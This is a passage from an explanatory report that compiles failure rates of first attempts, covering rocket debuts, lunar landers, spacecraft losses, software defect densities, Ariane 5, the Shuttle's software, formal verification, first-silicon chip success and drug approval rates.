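Such precautions can also fail on first use. KAIROS, a small rocket from the Japanese company Space One, exploded five seconds into its first flight in March 2024. Slingshot reports that the rocket's automatic safety system destroyed it over a minor problem with trajectory, speed and thrust because the system's limits were too strict. KAIROS lost control on its second flight, and the safety system worked correctly. The third flight, in 2026, also failed.

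### Early failure and mature reliability

New rockets improve quickly if their builders keep flying them. The next table compares Seradata's record of failures with Cross and Vesely's estimates for a hypothetical new American rocket whose earlier flights all succeeded.

| Flight | Failures recorded by Seradata | Cross and Vesely's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 11 of 22 (50%) | 13.4% |
| 2nd | 6 of 20 (30%) | 7.0% |
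| 3rd | 2 of 15 (13%) | 4.8% |
| 4th | 2 of 13 (15%) | 3.6% |
| 5th | 1 of 12 (8%) | 2.9% |

The two columns differ by a factor of about three or four, but both fall by roughly a factor of five over five flights. Some of the fall in Seradata's column comes from bad rockets dropping out. Conestoga, for example, failed once and never flew again, so it appears only in the first row.

One success does not show that a rocket is safe. In The Space Review's data, experienced developers failed on 38% of second flights, slightly more often than on first flights, and novices failed on 57%. New rockets took at least eight launches to get below twice the average failure rate. The Space Review also gives novices a nearly 100% chance of at least one failure in their first two launches. That is too high if the two flights are independent, because success rates of 27% on the first flight and 43% on the second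 give about a 12% chance of two successes.

United Launch Alliance, one of the most experienced launch companies in the world, flew its Vulcan rocket successfully on the first attempt in January 2024. In November 2026, the company lost a Vulcan and the 40 internet satellites aboard on the rocket's fifth flight, the first with six strap-on boosters. CBS News' *United Launch Alliance loses Vulcan rocket and 40 Amazon Leo internet satellites* (2026) calls it the company's "first outright failure". Vulcan's first attempt was a success if we count by rocket name, but counting by configuration, as NASA does, would add the 2026 flight as a failed first attempt.

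For comparison, McDowell's log, *Satellite statistics* on Jonathan's Space Pages, lists 403 failures to reach orbit in 7,390 attempts since 1957, or 5.5%. The failure rate has been lower in recent years. From 2023 to early December 2026 there were 1,098 orbital attempts, and 41 failed wholly or partly. The 25 debuts accounted for 12 failures and one partial failure. The other 1,073 launches accounted for the remaining 28, or 2.6%, so a new rocket's first flight was about 20 times as likely to fail wholly or partly as other launches.

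That comparison makes the industry look somewhat more reliable than it is, because one reliable rocket dominates the launches. SpaceX's Falcon rockets made 130 of the 286 launches in 2026 without a failure. The other 156 launches included 8 failures, or about 5%. Even Falcon 9 failed in July 2024, when a propellant leak froze parts of an upper-stage engine. The engine exploded, and SpaceX lost 20 satellites.

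Definitions also affect these figures. For 2025, Payload gives McDowell's count of 329 attempts, with 321 reaching orbit or coming close, a failure rate of 2.4%. Universe Magazine's *Confirmation of space trends* counts nine rockets that failed to reach orbit, excluding three failed Starship tests. A stricter log lists 13 failures in 330 attempts, or 3.9%. Such differences can raise an established rocket's failure rate by more than half, but they hardly matter for debuts, where half the rockets fail under most definitions.

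### Why risk models miss early failures

Engineers often estimate the risk of a launch with a *probabilistic risk assessment*. They list the ways a rocket could fail, give each part a probability of failing, and combine the probabilities into one figure. Cross and Vesely report that new rockets have failed much more often than such assessments predicted. On average, a rocket's first flight can be ten times as risky as a flight of the mature design.

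The reason is that these models usually describe a mature rocket, using probabilities that suit parts engineers have already tested, flown and improved. They leave out or underestimate the problems that early flights reveal: design errors, poor quality control, faulty installation and unexpected effects of the environment.

The models can also omit faults that affect several parts at once. Suppose a rocket has two guidance computers, either of which can fly it alone, and each fails on one flight in 1,000. If they fail independently, both fail on one flight in a million. But if there is also a 1% chance that a mistake in their shared software will stop both, the risk of losing both is about 10,000 times higher, and a third identical computer would not reduce it. A similar fault destroyed the first Ariane 5 in 1996. Testing the whole system might reveal such a fault, but engineers can do little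 of that before a rocket flies.

Adding up the parts is not itself the mistake. Cross and Vesely do the same for a hypothetical two-stage rocket, but they take each part's failure rate from the first two flights of past rockets. Upper-stage engines, for example, failed 3 times in 148 uses on such flights, which is 2.0% per engine and about 4.0% for a rocket with two of them. The chance that at least one kind of part fails is one minus the chance that they all work:

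1 − (0.987 × 0.971 × 0.988 × 0.960 × 0.986 × 0.980 × 0.986) ≈ 0.134

The factors cover the electronics, first-stage engines, solid boosters, upper-stage engines, stage separation, release of the nose cone that protects the payload, and steering of the engines. The result, 13.4%, includes design errors, because they caused some of the failures it is based on. But it can include only kinds of faults that have happened before. Cross and Vesely warn that rockets with new technology may fail in ways that no earlier rocket has.

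Nine of their 15 failures involved upper-stage engines, stage separation or the nose cone. These have to work high in the atmosphere or in space, in conditions that are hard to reproduce on the ground. The same weakness appeared in 2023, when the second stages of H3 and Terran 1 failed to ignite and Chollima-1's ignited too early. In all three cases the first stage worked. Engineers can fire a first stage on a test stand in conditions close to those it works in.

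### First landings on the Moon

A failed rocket usually leaves data, and often wreckage, for engineers to study. Failures far from Earth are harder to learn from, and nobody can go and repair the spacecraft. Controllers can still send new commands, but a Moon landing takes minutes and cannot be paused, so the craft has to act on its own.

Ten national programmes and private developers had tried to land an uncrewed spacecraft on the Moon by the end of 2025. This is how each one's first attempt went.

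| Developer | First attempt | Outcome | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1963 | Never left Earth orbit | 3 |
| United States | Surveyor 1, 1966 | Landed | None |
| China | Chang'e 3, 2013 | Landed | None |
| SpaceIL (Israel) | Beresheet, 2019 | Crashed | 3 |
| India | Chandrayaan-2, 2019 | Crashed | 3 |
| ispace (Japan) | Hakuto-R Mission 1, 2023 | Crashed | 3 |
| Astrobotic (US) | Peregrine, 2024 | Leaked propellant and never tried to land | 3 |
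| Japan's space agency | SLIM, 2024 | Landed upside down | 2 |
| Intuitive Machines (US) | Odysseus, 2024 | Landed and tipped over | 2 |
| Firefly (US) | Blue Ghost Mission 1, 2025 | Landed | None |

Five of the ten lost their spacecraft, and two more landed in the wrong position. The failure rate is 50% for level 3 (interval 22% to 78%) and 70% for level 2 or higher (interval 39% to 91%). Peregrine failed on its first attempt, but the Vulcan rocket that launched it succeeded on its own first flight.

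The list involves some judgement about which missions count as first attempts. In 1962 the United States launched Ranger 3, which carried a capsule meant to survive a rough landing, but the spacecraft missed the Moon. Japan's space agency lost a tiny lander in 2022 before it could try to land. Counting these two missions as the first attempts would raise the number of lost spacecraft from five to seven.

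Later attempts have had mixed results. India landed on the Moon on its second try in August 2023, days after Russia's Luna 25 crashed. Soviet engineers had landed several craft there, but Russia had not tried since the 1970s, and a country can lose experience as the people who have it retire. In 2025, ispace's second lander crashed and Intuitive Machines' second lander toppled over. Nobody attempted a landing in 2026 because all five planned missions slipped to 2027.

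The first ispace crash shows how a reasonable precaution can fail in untested conditions. As the lander passed over the rim of a crater, its altitude above the ground suddenly rose by about 3 kilometres. The software was designed to ignore readings that differed too much from its own estimate, so it rejected the correct altitude. The lander descended as if it were near the surface while still about 5 kilometres up, ran out of fuel and fell. The company had changed the landing site late in the project, and its simulations had not adequately covered the terrain on the new route.

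### Small satellites and a rescue with a deadline

Small satellites have a poor record as well. Stephen Jacklin of NASA reviewed those launched between 2000 and 2016 and found that 24% failed completely, another 11% failed in part, and a further 6% were lost with their rockets. Many came from universities and young companies building their first satellite, but not all were first attempts. Like Starship's, the failure rate also partly reflects a choice to accept more risk, since replacing a cheap satellite can cost less than testing it thoroughly.

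A single launch in February 2025 carried the second Intuitive Machines lander and three small spacecraft: a NASA probe to map water on the Moon, an asteroid prospector and a space tug. None of the small spacecraft completed its mission, mostly because of communication problems. Engineers can't diagnose a spacecraft they can't communicate with, so a fault that would take an hour to fix on a workbench can end the mission.

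A deadline can rule out a second attempt even when money and data are available. By 2025 NASA's Swift telescope was slowly falling out of orbit, and the agency hired the company Katalyst to build a craft to push it higher. Katalyst launched the craft, named LINK, in July 2026. LINK had a series of technical problems in orbit, and NASA abandoned the rescue in August. Katalyst could presumably have built a better craft, but there was not enough time to launch one before Swift fell back into the atmosphere on 4 November.

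### Mars Observer

NASA launched Mars Observer, its first mission to Mars since the 1970s, in September 1992. On 21 August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit, the spacecraft began to pressurise its fuel tanks. Controllers had planned for it to switch off its radio transmitter during this step, to protect the transmitter from the shock of small explosive valves, but they never heard from the spacecraft again.

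The radio was off when the spacecraft failed, so there were no data from that moment. Investigators led by the US Naval Research Laboratory could not prove what had happened, but they judged that the most likely cause was a slow leak. During the 11-month journey, some of the oxidiser, the chemical that burns the fuel, had probably seeped past valves into the wrong pipes. When the tanks were pressurised, it would have met fuel there and burst a pipe, sending the spacecraft into a spin.

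The propulsion system came from Earth-orbiting satellites, which pressurise their tanks soon after launch, so a little leakage over a few days does not matter. Engineers had relied on its good record without asking enough about the one condition that had changed. As with the 787's batteries, using a familiar part in a new setting had made it novel.

The loss of Mars Observer was a level 3 failure with no chance of correction, but it did not end the exploration of Mars. In 1996 NASA launched Mars Global Surveyor, which carried spare copies of several of the lost instruments and worked for about ten years. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would rule out this kind of recovery, in which people correct the next attempt after one fails. Other spacecraft that nobody could repair, such as the Curiosity rover and the Webb telescope, succeeded the first time.

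### Viking 1

Viking 1, the first American attempt to land on Mars, succeeded in July 1976. NASA designed the lander to work on the surface for 90 days, and it lasted more than six years.

In November 1982 controllers sent the lander new software to help its ageing batteries hold their charge. The update accidentally overwrote the data that the lander used to aim its antenna at the Earth, and contact was lost. Sending the old data again would have fixed the problem, but the lander could no longer receive it. Controllers tried for months to restore contact and then gave up.

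Its loss was level 3, and an attempted correction caused it. An update is also new and running in real conditions for the first time, so it can fail too. Engineers can usually undo a bad update with another one, but not if the first breaks the only channel through which they send updates. Many spacecraft now guard against this by switching to a backup receiver or a safe mode when they have received no signal from Earth for a set time, though this works only if no update can damage the safeguard.

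## Software and computer chips

Unlike Viking 1's controllers, programmers can usually repair a bad update, often within hours, so most software failures do little harm. Almost every large program has defects at release, but most stay at level 1 on the severity scale. Chip defects are harder to fix. Engineers test a chip's design in simulation, but they can't change its circuits after the factory has made it. In the latest industry survey, only 5% of respondents said that the first version of their chip was good enough for production.

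### Defects per thousand lines of code

Researchers often measure software quality by *defect density*, the number of known defects per 1,000 lines of code. *Empirical Characterization of Software Quality* (Shah, 2014) collected densities for 109 projects from published papers, counting only defects found after release. The densities ranged from 0.05 to nearly 50, with a median of 4.3 and a mean of 7.47.

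At such densities, a large program without defects is very unlikely. If defects occur independently, the chance that a program of *L* thousand lines with density *d* has none is

e^(−*dL*)

At the median defect density, a 1,000-line program has a 1.4% chance of having no defects. At the lowest density in Shah's collection, a 100,000-line program has a 0.7% chance. Larger projects had fewer defects per line, with a mean of 8.6 per thousand lines for projects under 400,000 lines and about 0.4 for the five with more than two million. Even at the lower rate, two million lines would contain about 760 defects.

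The papers that Shah used did not all count defects the same way. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, applied one method to 20 established open-source projects, which had more than 3,000 automated tests each on average. They took a snapshot of each project on 1 January 2025 and searched the next 18 months of changes for fixes to bugs already present in the snapshot. They found 2,457 bugs, or about 2.2 per 1,000 lines, although they rejected 12 of the 100 they checked by hand. They estimate that maintainers would fix 7,200 to 9,400 of the bugs in the snapshots within ten years, or 6 to 8 per 1,000 lines.

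Paina and colleagues also had AI coding agents search the same code. About 85% of the bugs the agents reported were real, but the maintainers had fixed few of them. The researchers' estimates imply that more than two-thirds of the real bugs would remain after ten years. Counting fixes therefore underestimates the true density of bugs, and people can use software for years without most of its bugs bothering them enough to get fixed.

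A low defect density can also result from a limited search. Synopsys' *Coverity Scan Report Finds Open Source Software Quality Outpaces Proprietary Code* (2014) reports 0.59 defects per 1,000 lines for open-source C and C++ programs, based on an automated scan. Such a scan finds only the kinds of defect that the tool can recognise, as *Coverity Scan 2012* notes about an earlier edition. The reported density had doubled since 2008, but the company had added checks in the meantime.

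| Code | What the figure counts | Defects per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| 109 projects (Shah) | Known defects after release | 4.3 (median) |
| 20 open-source projects (Paina and colleagues) | Bugs that maintainers fixed within 18 months | 2.2 |
| The same 20 projects | Bugs they would fix within ten years | 6 to 8 |
| Open-source C and C++ (Synopsys) | Defects that an automated scan detected | 0.59 |

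Testing before release can remove most of the defects that users would otherwise notice. *Algorithm-driven Development* (2026) describes a project of 22,444 lines in which testers found 110 defects and users reported only two more after release. One project is weak evidence. Two known defects are tolerable, though, if the developer can fix every copy of the program at almost no cost.

Developers also have less reason to test software that is easy to patch. A company that can fix a fault the day after release may sensibly release earlier, much as SpaceX chose to launch Starship before it was confident of reaching orbit. The number of defects in ordinary software is therefore weak evidence of what programmers could achieve if they had no second chance. Patches are less useful when people discover a fault only after it has caused damage, or when nobody can reach the system in time.

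### The CHAOS reports

The most quoted failure rates for software come from the CHAOS reports by the Standish Group, a research and consulting firm. Standish traditionally called a project successful if it finished on time and on budget with the planned features, "challenged" if it finished but missed one of these targets, and failed if it was cancelled. The first report, in 1994, gave a success rate of 16%. The Standish Group's *CHAOS Summary 2009* (2009) reports that 28% of projects succeeded and 23% failed in 2000, which leaves 49% challenged.

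These figures do not measure how often software fails on first use. A program that arrives six months late and then works perfectly counts as "challenged," and a cancelled project is never used.

The Chaos Report figures are also poor measures of how well projects go. *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*, by Eveleens and Verhoef, argues that the report's definitions test only how accurately people estimated cost, time and features, and penalise errors in only one direction. If two teams each take ten months to build the same program, but one promised it in eight months and the other in fourteen, the first project is classed as "challenged" and the second as "successful". A manager can therefore improve the figures by padding every estimate.

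The sample may also have been biased. In a column in Communications of the ACM, Robert Glass quotes Standish's account of asking executives to "share failure stories" for its original survey. If most of the data came from that request, a high failure rate was almost guaranteed. Glass could not tell how much did, because Standish had rebuffed researchers who asked about its methods. An influential US government study had earlier made a similar mistake by covering projects already known to be failing.

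Other studies suggest that the early reports exaggerated. Jorgensen and Molokken-Ostvold (2006), in *How large are software cost overruns?*, compared Standish's average cost overrun of 189% in 1994 with other surveys, which had found overruns of about a third. Standish's figure for 2008 was 54%. Flyvbjerg and Budzier's *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (2011) covers 1,471 large projects with an average overrun of 27%, but one in six went over budget by about 200% on average. These two figures are more informative than a single success rate because they separate the typical project from the rare disaster, but they still measure budgets and not whether the software worked.

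Standish changed its definition of success in 2015. According to *Key Lessons from Standish's 2015 Chaos Report* (2015), it stopped requiring projects to deliver their planned features because many that met the old definition had left their customers unsatisfied. Figures from before and after the change are not comparable, and neither set should be used to estimate how often first attempts fail.

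### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5, a European heavy rocket, took off on 4 June 1996 and broke up about 40 seconds later. An inquiry board led by Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to code that had worked well on Ariane 4.

Ariane 5 had two identical units, a main one and a backup, that measured its position and movement. Both ran software from Ariane 4, including a routine that aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4, the routine kept running briefly after liftoff so that engineers could restart an interrupted countdown quickly. It served no purpose after liftoff on Ariane 5, but nobody had removed it.

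The routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that could hold at most 32,767. The number never got that large on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 followed a different path and built up horizontal speed much faster, so the number no longer fitted. The backup unit shut down, and the main unit did the same a fraction of a second later. The main unit then sent a diagnostic message, which the flight computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct an error that didn't exist, and the rocket turned so sharply that it began to break apart.

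The programmers had considered this danger and protected four of seven similar conversions. They left the other three unprotected to save computing power because they believed those numbers could not get too large, which was true for Ariane 4. Nobody tested the units before the flight with data from Ariane 5's planned path. The board concluded that such a test was possible and would have revealed the fault.

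This case is classified here as one first flight of a new rocket with a reused component, and as a level 3 failure. The failure destroyed four scientific satellites, which the European Space Agency later rebuilt and launched on other rockets. Engineers had trusted the reused component because of its good record elsewhere, as with Mars Observer's propulsion system. The backup didn't help, because it ran the same code in the same conditions.

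Reused code has also killed people. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and several of them died. Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) explains that some of the machine's software came from an earlier model, the Therac-20. The Therac-20 had at least one of the same bugs, but separate hardware safeguards kept the bug from hurting anyone. The manufacturer left those safeguards out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software.

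That is a level 4 failure. The software could be corrected, but the accidents continued for 19 months, partly because the manufacturer at first did not believe its machine could have caused them.

### The Space Shuttle's software

NASA's Space Shuttle software shows how few errors a program can have when its developers spend heavily on avoiding them. *They Write the Right Stuff* (Fishman, 1996) reports that the last three versions of the Shuttle's main flight program each had one known error in 420,000 lines, or about 0.002 per 1,000 lines. A commercial program of similar complexity would have had about 5,000 errors.

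The Space Shuttle's software took an unusual effort to produce. About 275 people worked on it, according to the National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996), and NASA spent another six to nine months checking each new version before it flew. The specification for one 6,366-line change, which let the Shuttle navigate by satellite, ran to 2,500 pages.

Fishman's description of the software as "bug-free" was too generous, since there had been little time to find faults in the latest versions. Orr (2015), in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, reports that in January 1986, almost five years after the first flight, the program still had more than 300 errors that engineers would discover over the next 25 years. Orr, who had helped check the software, lists seven errors that could have killed a crew and were present on real missions or launch attempts.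 Four were present on the first flight in 1981.

None of the seven Shuttle software faults caused an accident. Six could do harm only under rare conditions. The seventh was much more likely to do harm, but engineers fixed it in 1984, before the Shuttle flew with it. One of the six could freeze all four main computers if the third engine failed about one second after the second engine did. A crew encountered this fault in a simulator a few months after the first flight, and the backup computer took over successfully.

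The first flight therefore succeeded with at least four potentially fatal defects aboard. Orr estimates that engineers had already removed about 55 errors of that severity, so preparation mattered a great deal, but the crew was also lucky that nothing triggered the remaining ones.

Small changes could also be dangerous. For the fifth mission, programmers turned a fixed limit of 0.05 g into an adjustable setting, and an error in converting units changed it to 1.61 g. Because the change looked simple, they had inspected it but not tested it. In some emergencies, the error would have left the thrusters without fuel. Astronauts discovered it in training, before the software flew.

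Testing alone could not have shown that the Shuttle's software was safe enough. The National Research Council's report explains that engineers would have to test for far longer than a program's working life to demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in ten million hours. If a program runs for *T* hours without failing, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*T* per hour. Demonstrating a rate of one failure in ten million hours would therefore take 30 million hours without a failure, or about 3,400 years. Running a thousand copies at once would reduce this to 3.4 years, but only if the tests reproduced the conditions of real flights.

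### Formal verification

*Formal verification* is a machine-checked proof that code meets a specification. Engineers state in formal logic what the program must do. They then describe the code's behaviour in the same logic and prove that it meets the specification for every possible input, whereas a test covers only one set of inputs. A separate program, the proof checker, confirms every step of the proof.

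A proof holds only under its assumptions. Engineers could have proved that the conversion in Ariane's software never overflowed at the speeds an Ariane 4 could reach. The proof would have been correct, but Ariane 5 would still have crashed because it exceeded those speeds. The proof would have helped mainly by putting the assumption in writing, where somebody might have noticed that it no longer held.

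The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls what other programs can do. Klein and colleagues' *seL4* (2009) describes a proof that about 8,700 lines of its code match their specification. Testing and early use had found only 16 defects in the code, and the verification found another 144, for a total of about 18 per 1,000 lines. The whole effort took about 20 person-years.

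Programmers can build a useful program of several thousand lines that does exactly what its specification requires, but the guarantee depends on the proof's assumptions. The original proof of the seL4 kernel assumed that the compiler, the start-up code and the processor worked correctly. In 2018 researchers revealed Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let programs read memory that should have been off limits to them. The flaw did not invalidate the proof, but seL4 could not protect that memory on affected chips until its developers added a workaround.

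*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three verified systems for coordinating groups of computers and found 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or return wrong results. Most were in the unverified code that connected the verified part to the outside world, and the others were in the specifications and the verification tools. The study found no errors in the core methods that the proofs covered. Similarly, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang et al., 2011) found hundreds of bugs in unverified compilers, but the only ones it found in CompCert, a verified compiler, were in parts that the proof did not cover.

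Cost used to confine such proofs to small and critical programs, but that is changing quickly. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The company's AI model Claude wrote the proofs in a project with Theorem, in some cases after patching bugs in the code.

Some of these proofs establish much less than seL4's. The proofs for one library, which supports RISC-V processors, show that test programs running one task at a time cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The library could still compute the wrong answer. But memory errors cause many security holes, and ruling them out across 123 libraries would have been a huge task for human experts.

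If proving software correct keeps getting easier, the high defect densities of past software will become a worse guide to what careful developers can achieve. Writing the specification may then be harder than proving that a program meets it. People can define precisely what it means for a program not to corrupt memory, but nobody can yet describe as precisely everything an AI model should and shouldn't do.

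### First-silicon success

Chip designers have a strong reason to get a design right before building it. At the most advanced factories, one set of masks, the stencils that print a chip's circuits, costs tens of millions of dollars, according to Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*. Designers are also well placed to catch errors early, because the physics is well understood and they can simulate a chip's logic in detail.

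Engineers call the first chips made from a new design *first silicon*. If the design is good enough for production without changes, the project has achieved first-silicon success. Otherwise, the engineers correct the design and have the factory make a new version, called a *respin*. The rate of first-silicon success is an unusually clear measure for a study of first attempts because each design has only two possible outcomes. It also tests transfer directly, since it measures how often designs that passed their simulations work once built.

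The longest series of figures comes from a survey that Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software, runs with the Wilson Research Group.

| Survey year | First-silicon success | How the survey found participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2020 | 30% to 33%, except 26% in 2018 | Industry lists |
| 2022 | 24% | Industry lists |
| 2024 | 14.4% | Sample provider |
| 2026 | 5% | Sample provider |

The figures up to 2020 are from Siemens' *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*, the 2022 figure is from Siemens' *Part 12*, and the last two are from Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). The figures describe new chip designs, about two-thirds of which needed a respin even in the best years.

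The 5% figure covers only the 320 of 604 participants in Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) who worked on chips with fixed circuits. The other 284 worked on FPGAs, whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. If all 320 answered the question, 5% is about 16 people, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 8%. This interval treats each answer as a separate project, although several participants may have worked on the same chip.

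The change in recruitment makes the long decline hard to interpret. Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that until 2022 the survey drew on industry lists, including the members of a training site that Siemens runs. Since 2024, a company that supplies survey participants has done the recruiting, which seems to have brought in more people responsible for whole systems. Siemens therefore warns against comparing exact figures across the change. However, Siemens' *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) says that the 2024 survey still used industry lists, so the date of the change is not entirely clear.

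The fall from 24% to 14.4% may therefore come partly from asking different people. The earlier fall from 32% in 2020 to 24% in 2022 does not have this problem. Neither does the later fall from 14.4% to 5%, provided those two surveys recruited in the same way. However, an especially large number of participants in the 2026 survey worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to design. First-silicon success has probably become much rarer, but the surveys do not establish that chip designers were six times as likely to succeed in 2020 as in 2026.

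A low success rate helps Siemens sell its tools for finding design errors. Its article on system companies attributes the decline partly to firms underestimating such checking, and ends by recommending Siemens products. Siemens also wrote the questions and analysed the answers, although it left its customer list out of the 2024 sample. Its commercial interest is a good reason to be careful with its explanations, but a weaker reason to doubt the decline itself, since Siemens had the same interest when it reported 30%.

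Greater complexity can't be the whole explanation. Siemens' *Conclusion* (2015) reports that in the 2014 survey 34% of the largest designs succeeded first time, compared with 27% of the smallest. Teams working on small designs were less likely to use the most thorough checking methods, which may be why they did worse. Siemens also thinks that carmakers and other companies new to chip design are having particular trouble. It gives no figures for them, but such trouble would match the poor record of novice rocket developers.

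In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, an executive at the design-software company Synopsys says that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. A team that has paid for several versions in advance may choose to send the first to the factory early, so part of the 95% reflects that choice. Many designs also need a respin because the specification changed, not because a prediction failed.

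A respin is rarely a disaster, because engineers usually find the fault in a laboratory, before any customer has the chip. They lose time and money, so most respins are level 1 failures, or level 2 if the first version cannot do its job at all. First silicon is closer to an airliner's maiden flight, and it is not a first attempt in the strict sense of this report because the chip is not yet in the product it was built for.

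The survey also measures faults that reach customers in FPGA projects, and in 2024 it found that 87% of those projects had let at least one significant bug into production. The famous example among chips with fixed circuits is Intel's Pentium processor, which in rare cases gave wrong answers to division problems. No patch could correct the circuits, but Intel could still correct its mistake by replacing the chips. It offered replacements in 1994 and set aside $475 million to cover the cost.

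### Parts that work alone and fail together

Engineers usually check a complicated chip in pieces, because nobody can simulate everything it might do. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* argues that the hardest faults now arise from interactions between the pieces. The finished product can fail under real conditions even when each circuit meets its specification and the software runs correctly on a simulated chip.

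A chip can fail even when each of its blocks meets its own specification. Suppose one block must answer requests within ten microseconds, and a second restarts the first if no answer has come after twelve. A third block saves power by halving the chip's speed when it gets hot. Each block passes its own tests. On a hot day, though, answers that used to take nine microseconds take eighteen, so the second block keeps restarting the first, and the chip stops working. The designers of the first two blocks assumed the chip would always run at full speed, and the designers of the third did not know about that assumption.

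The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts. A chip with 50 blocks has 1,225 pairs that might interfere, and one with 100 blocks has 4,950. The example above needed three blocks, and there are 161,700 ways to choose three from 100. Most of these combinations are harmless, but engineers do not always know which ones to test.

The Shuttle had several faults of this kind. Its first launch attempt stopped about 20 minutes before liftoff because the backup computer could not start properly while the four main computers were already running (Garman, 1981, *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World*). Orr reports that in 1983 engineers found that the main software was sending four guidance numbers to the backup in the wrong order. The main computers would have flown correctly, so tests of the main software alone did not reveal the mistake, but the first test of the main and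 backup software together found it immediately.

The most dangerous case involved the commands that separated the Shuttle's boosters in flight. In 1984 engineers realised that two pieces of software could sometimes run at once and disrupt the timing between the "arm" and "fire" commands. They believed the hardware would tolerate this but asked for a test, which showed that it would not. NASA halted preparations for a launch only hours away. Orr puts the chance of the bad timing at one in six. In June the same shuttle had come within six seconds of launching with this fault before an engine problem stopped the countdown.

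## New drugs

About 7% of the programmes that begin testing a drug in people end in an approved treatment. The 93% failure rate is close to the 95% for first silicon and far higher than the rate for new rockets, but most of those drugs failed because they did not work well enough or because a company lost interest in them. Serious harm is much rarer, and drug developers have learned to limit it by giving a new drug to a few people at a time.

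### From the first dose to approval

A company first tests a new drug in cells and animals, then in people in three phases. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) gives the usual size of each phase, based on guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In Phase I, doctors give the drug to 20 to 100 people to find a safe dose. In Phase II, they give it to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In Phase III, they compare it with the alternatives in 300 to 3,000 patients. If the results are good, the company asks the regulator for approval.

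The *likelihood of approval* is the share of programmes entering Phase I that end in approval. A programme is usually one drug for one disease, so a drug tried against five diseases counts five times. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) analysed 10,954 programmes from 2014 to 2023. The table compares its results with a 2021 analysis by BIO, a US biotechnology trade group.

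| Stage | BIO, 2011 to 2020 | Chancellor, 2014 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I to Phase II | 52.0% | 47.3% |
| Phase II to Phase III | 28.9% | 28.0% |
| Phase III to application | 57.8% | 55.0% |
| Application to approval | 90.6% | 91.8% |
| Likelihood of approval | 7.9% | 6.7% |

The last row is the product of the four above it. For Chancellor's figures:

0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 ≈ 0.067

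Of 1,000 programmes that start Phase I, 473 reach Phase II, 132 reach Phase III, 73 apply for approval and 67 get it. Phase II stops a larger share of the programmes that enter it than any other stage does, because it is usually the first serious test of whether the drug works.

The chance of passing Phase I fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to under 40% in 2021–23. Chancellor attributes the fall to companies dropping weak drugs sooner, because they now often include patients in Phase I and look for early signs of benefit. That would be an improvement in testing, but it should also have left better drugs for the later phases, and success rates there fell too.

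The likelihood of approval depends heavily on the disease. Chancellor puts it at 19.1% for blood disorders, 8.4% for infectious diseases, 5.3% for neurology, 4.7% for cancer and 4.5% for respiratory diseases. Cancer drugs make up a growing share of all programmes, which pulls the average down.

More recent figures show little change. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that industry-wide success rates were the same in 2025 as the year before. Citeline's *Annual Completed Clinical Trials 2025* (2026) gives a success rate of 36%, up from 33%, but that is the rate for individual trials, and a drug has to succeed in several to reach the market.

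### Why the estimates disagree

Other estimates of the likelihood of approval are about twice as high. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) gives two estimates from the same 2000–2015 data, 6.9% by one method and 13.8% by another.

The lower figure comes from a *phase-by-phase* calculation, which uses only the moves between phases recorded in the database. The higher one comes from a *path-by-path* calculation, which follows each programme from start to finish and fills in missing steps. Suppose a database lists 100 programmes in Phase II, and 30 of them go on to Phase III. It also lists 20 programmes in Phase III with no record of Phase II. The phase-by-phase method leaves out those 20 and gives 30/100, or 30%. The path-by-path method counts them as having passed Phase II and gives 50/120, or 42%.

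Filling in the gaps makes sense, since a drug in Phase III has normally passed Phase II. But it can add only successes, because a drug that failed in an unrecorded early trial has no later trials to show that it existed. The true rate for those years is therefore probably between the two figures.

Stalled programmes cause another problem, because companies often abandon a drug without announcing it and analysts must decide when to count it as a failure. Wong and colleagues treated a programme as dead if nothing followed within 360 days of a Phase I trial, 540 days of Phase II or 900 days of Phase III. Such choices can greatly change the success rate. *A cross-sectional study on the first-in-human trials of anticancer drugs* followed up 261 US trials that began between 2007 and 2017. Regulators had approved 27 of the drugs, companies had withdrawn 7, and the other 227 were still in development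 or had an unknown status. The success rate is 10% if all 227 count as failures and 79% if they are left out. The 10% figure is too low, since some of those drugs may yet succeed, but it is much closer to the truth than 79%.

Analysts also disagree about whether to count each drug once or once for every disease it is tested against. A drug that fails against four diseases and works against a fifth is one success by the first method, but one success and four failures by the second, which Chancellor used. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, used the first and found that the likelihood of first approval averaged 14.3% across 18 large companies, ranging from 8% to 23%. Pooling the companies' drugs gives 274 approvals for 2,092 drugs, or 13.1%.

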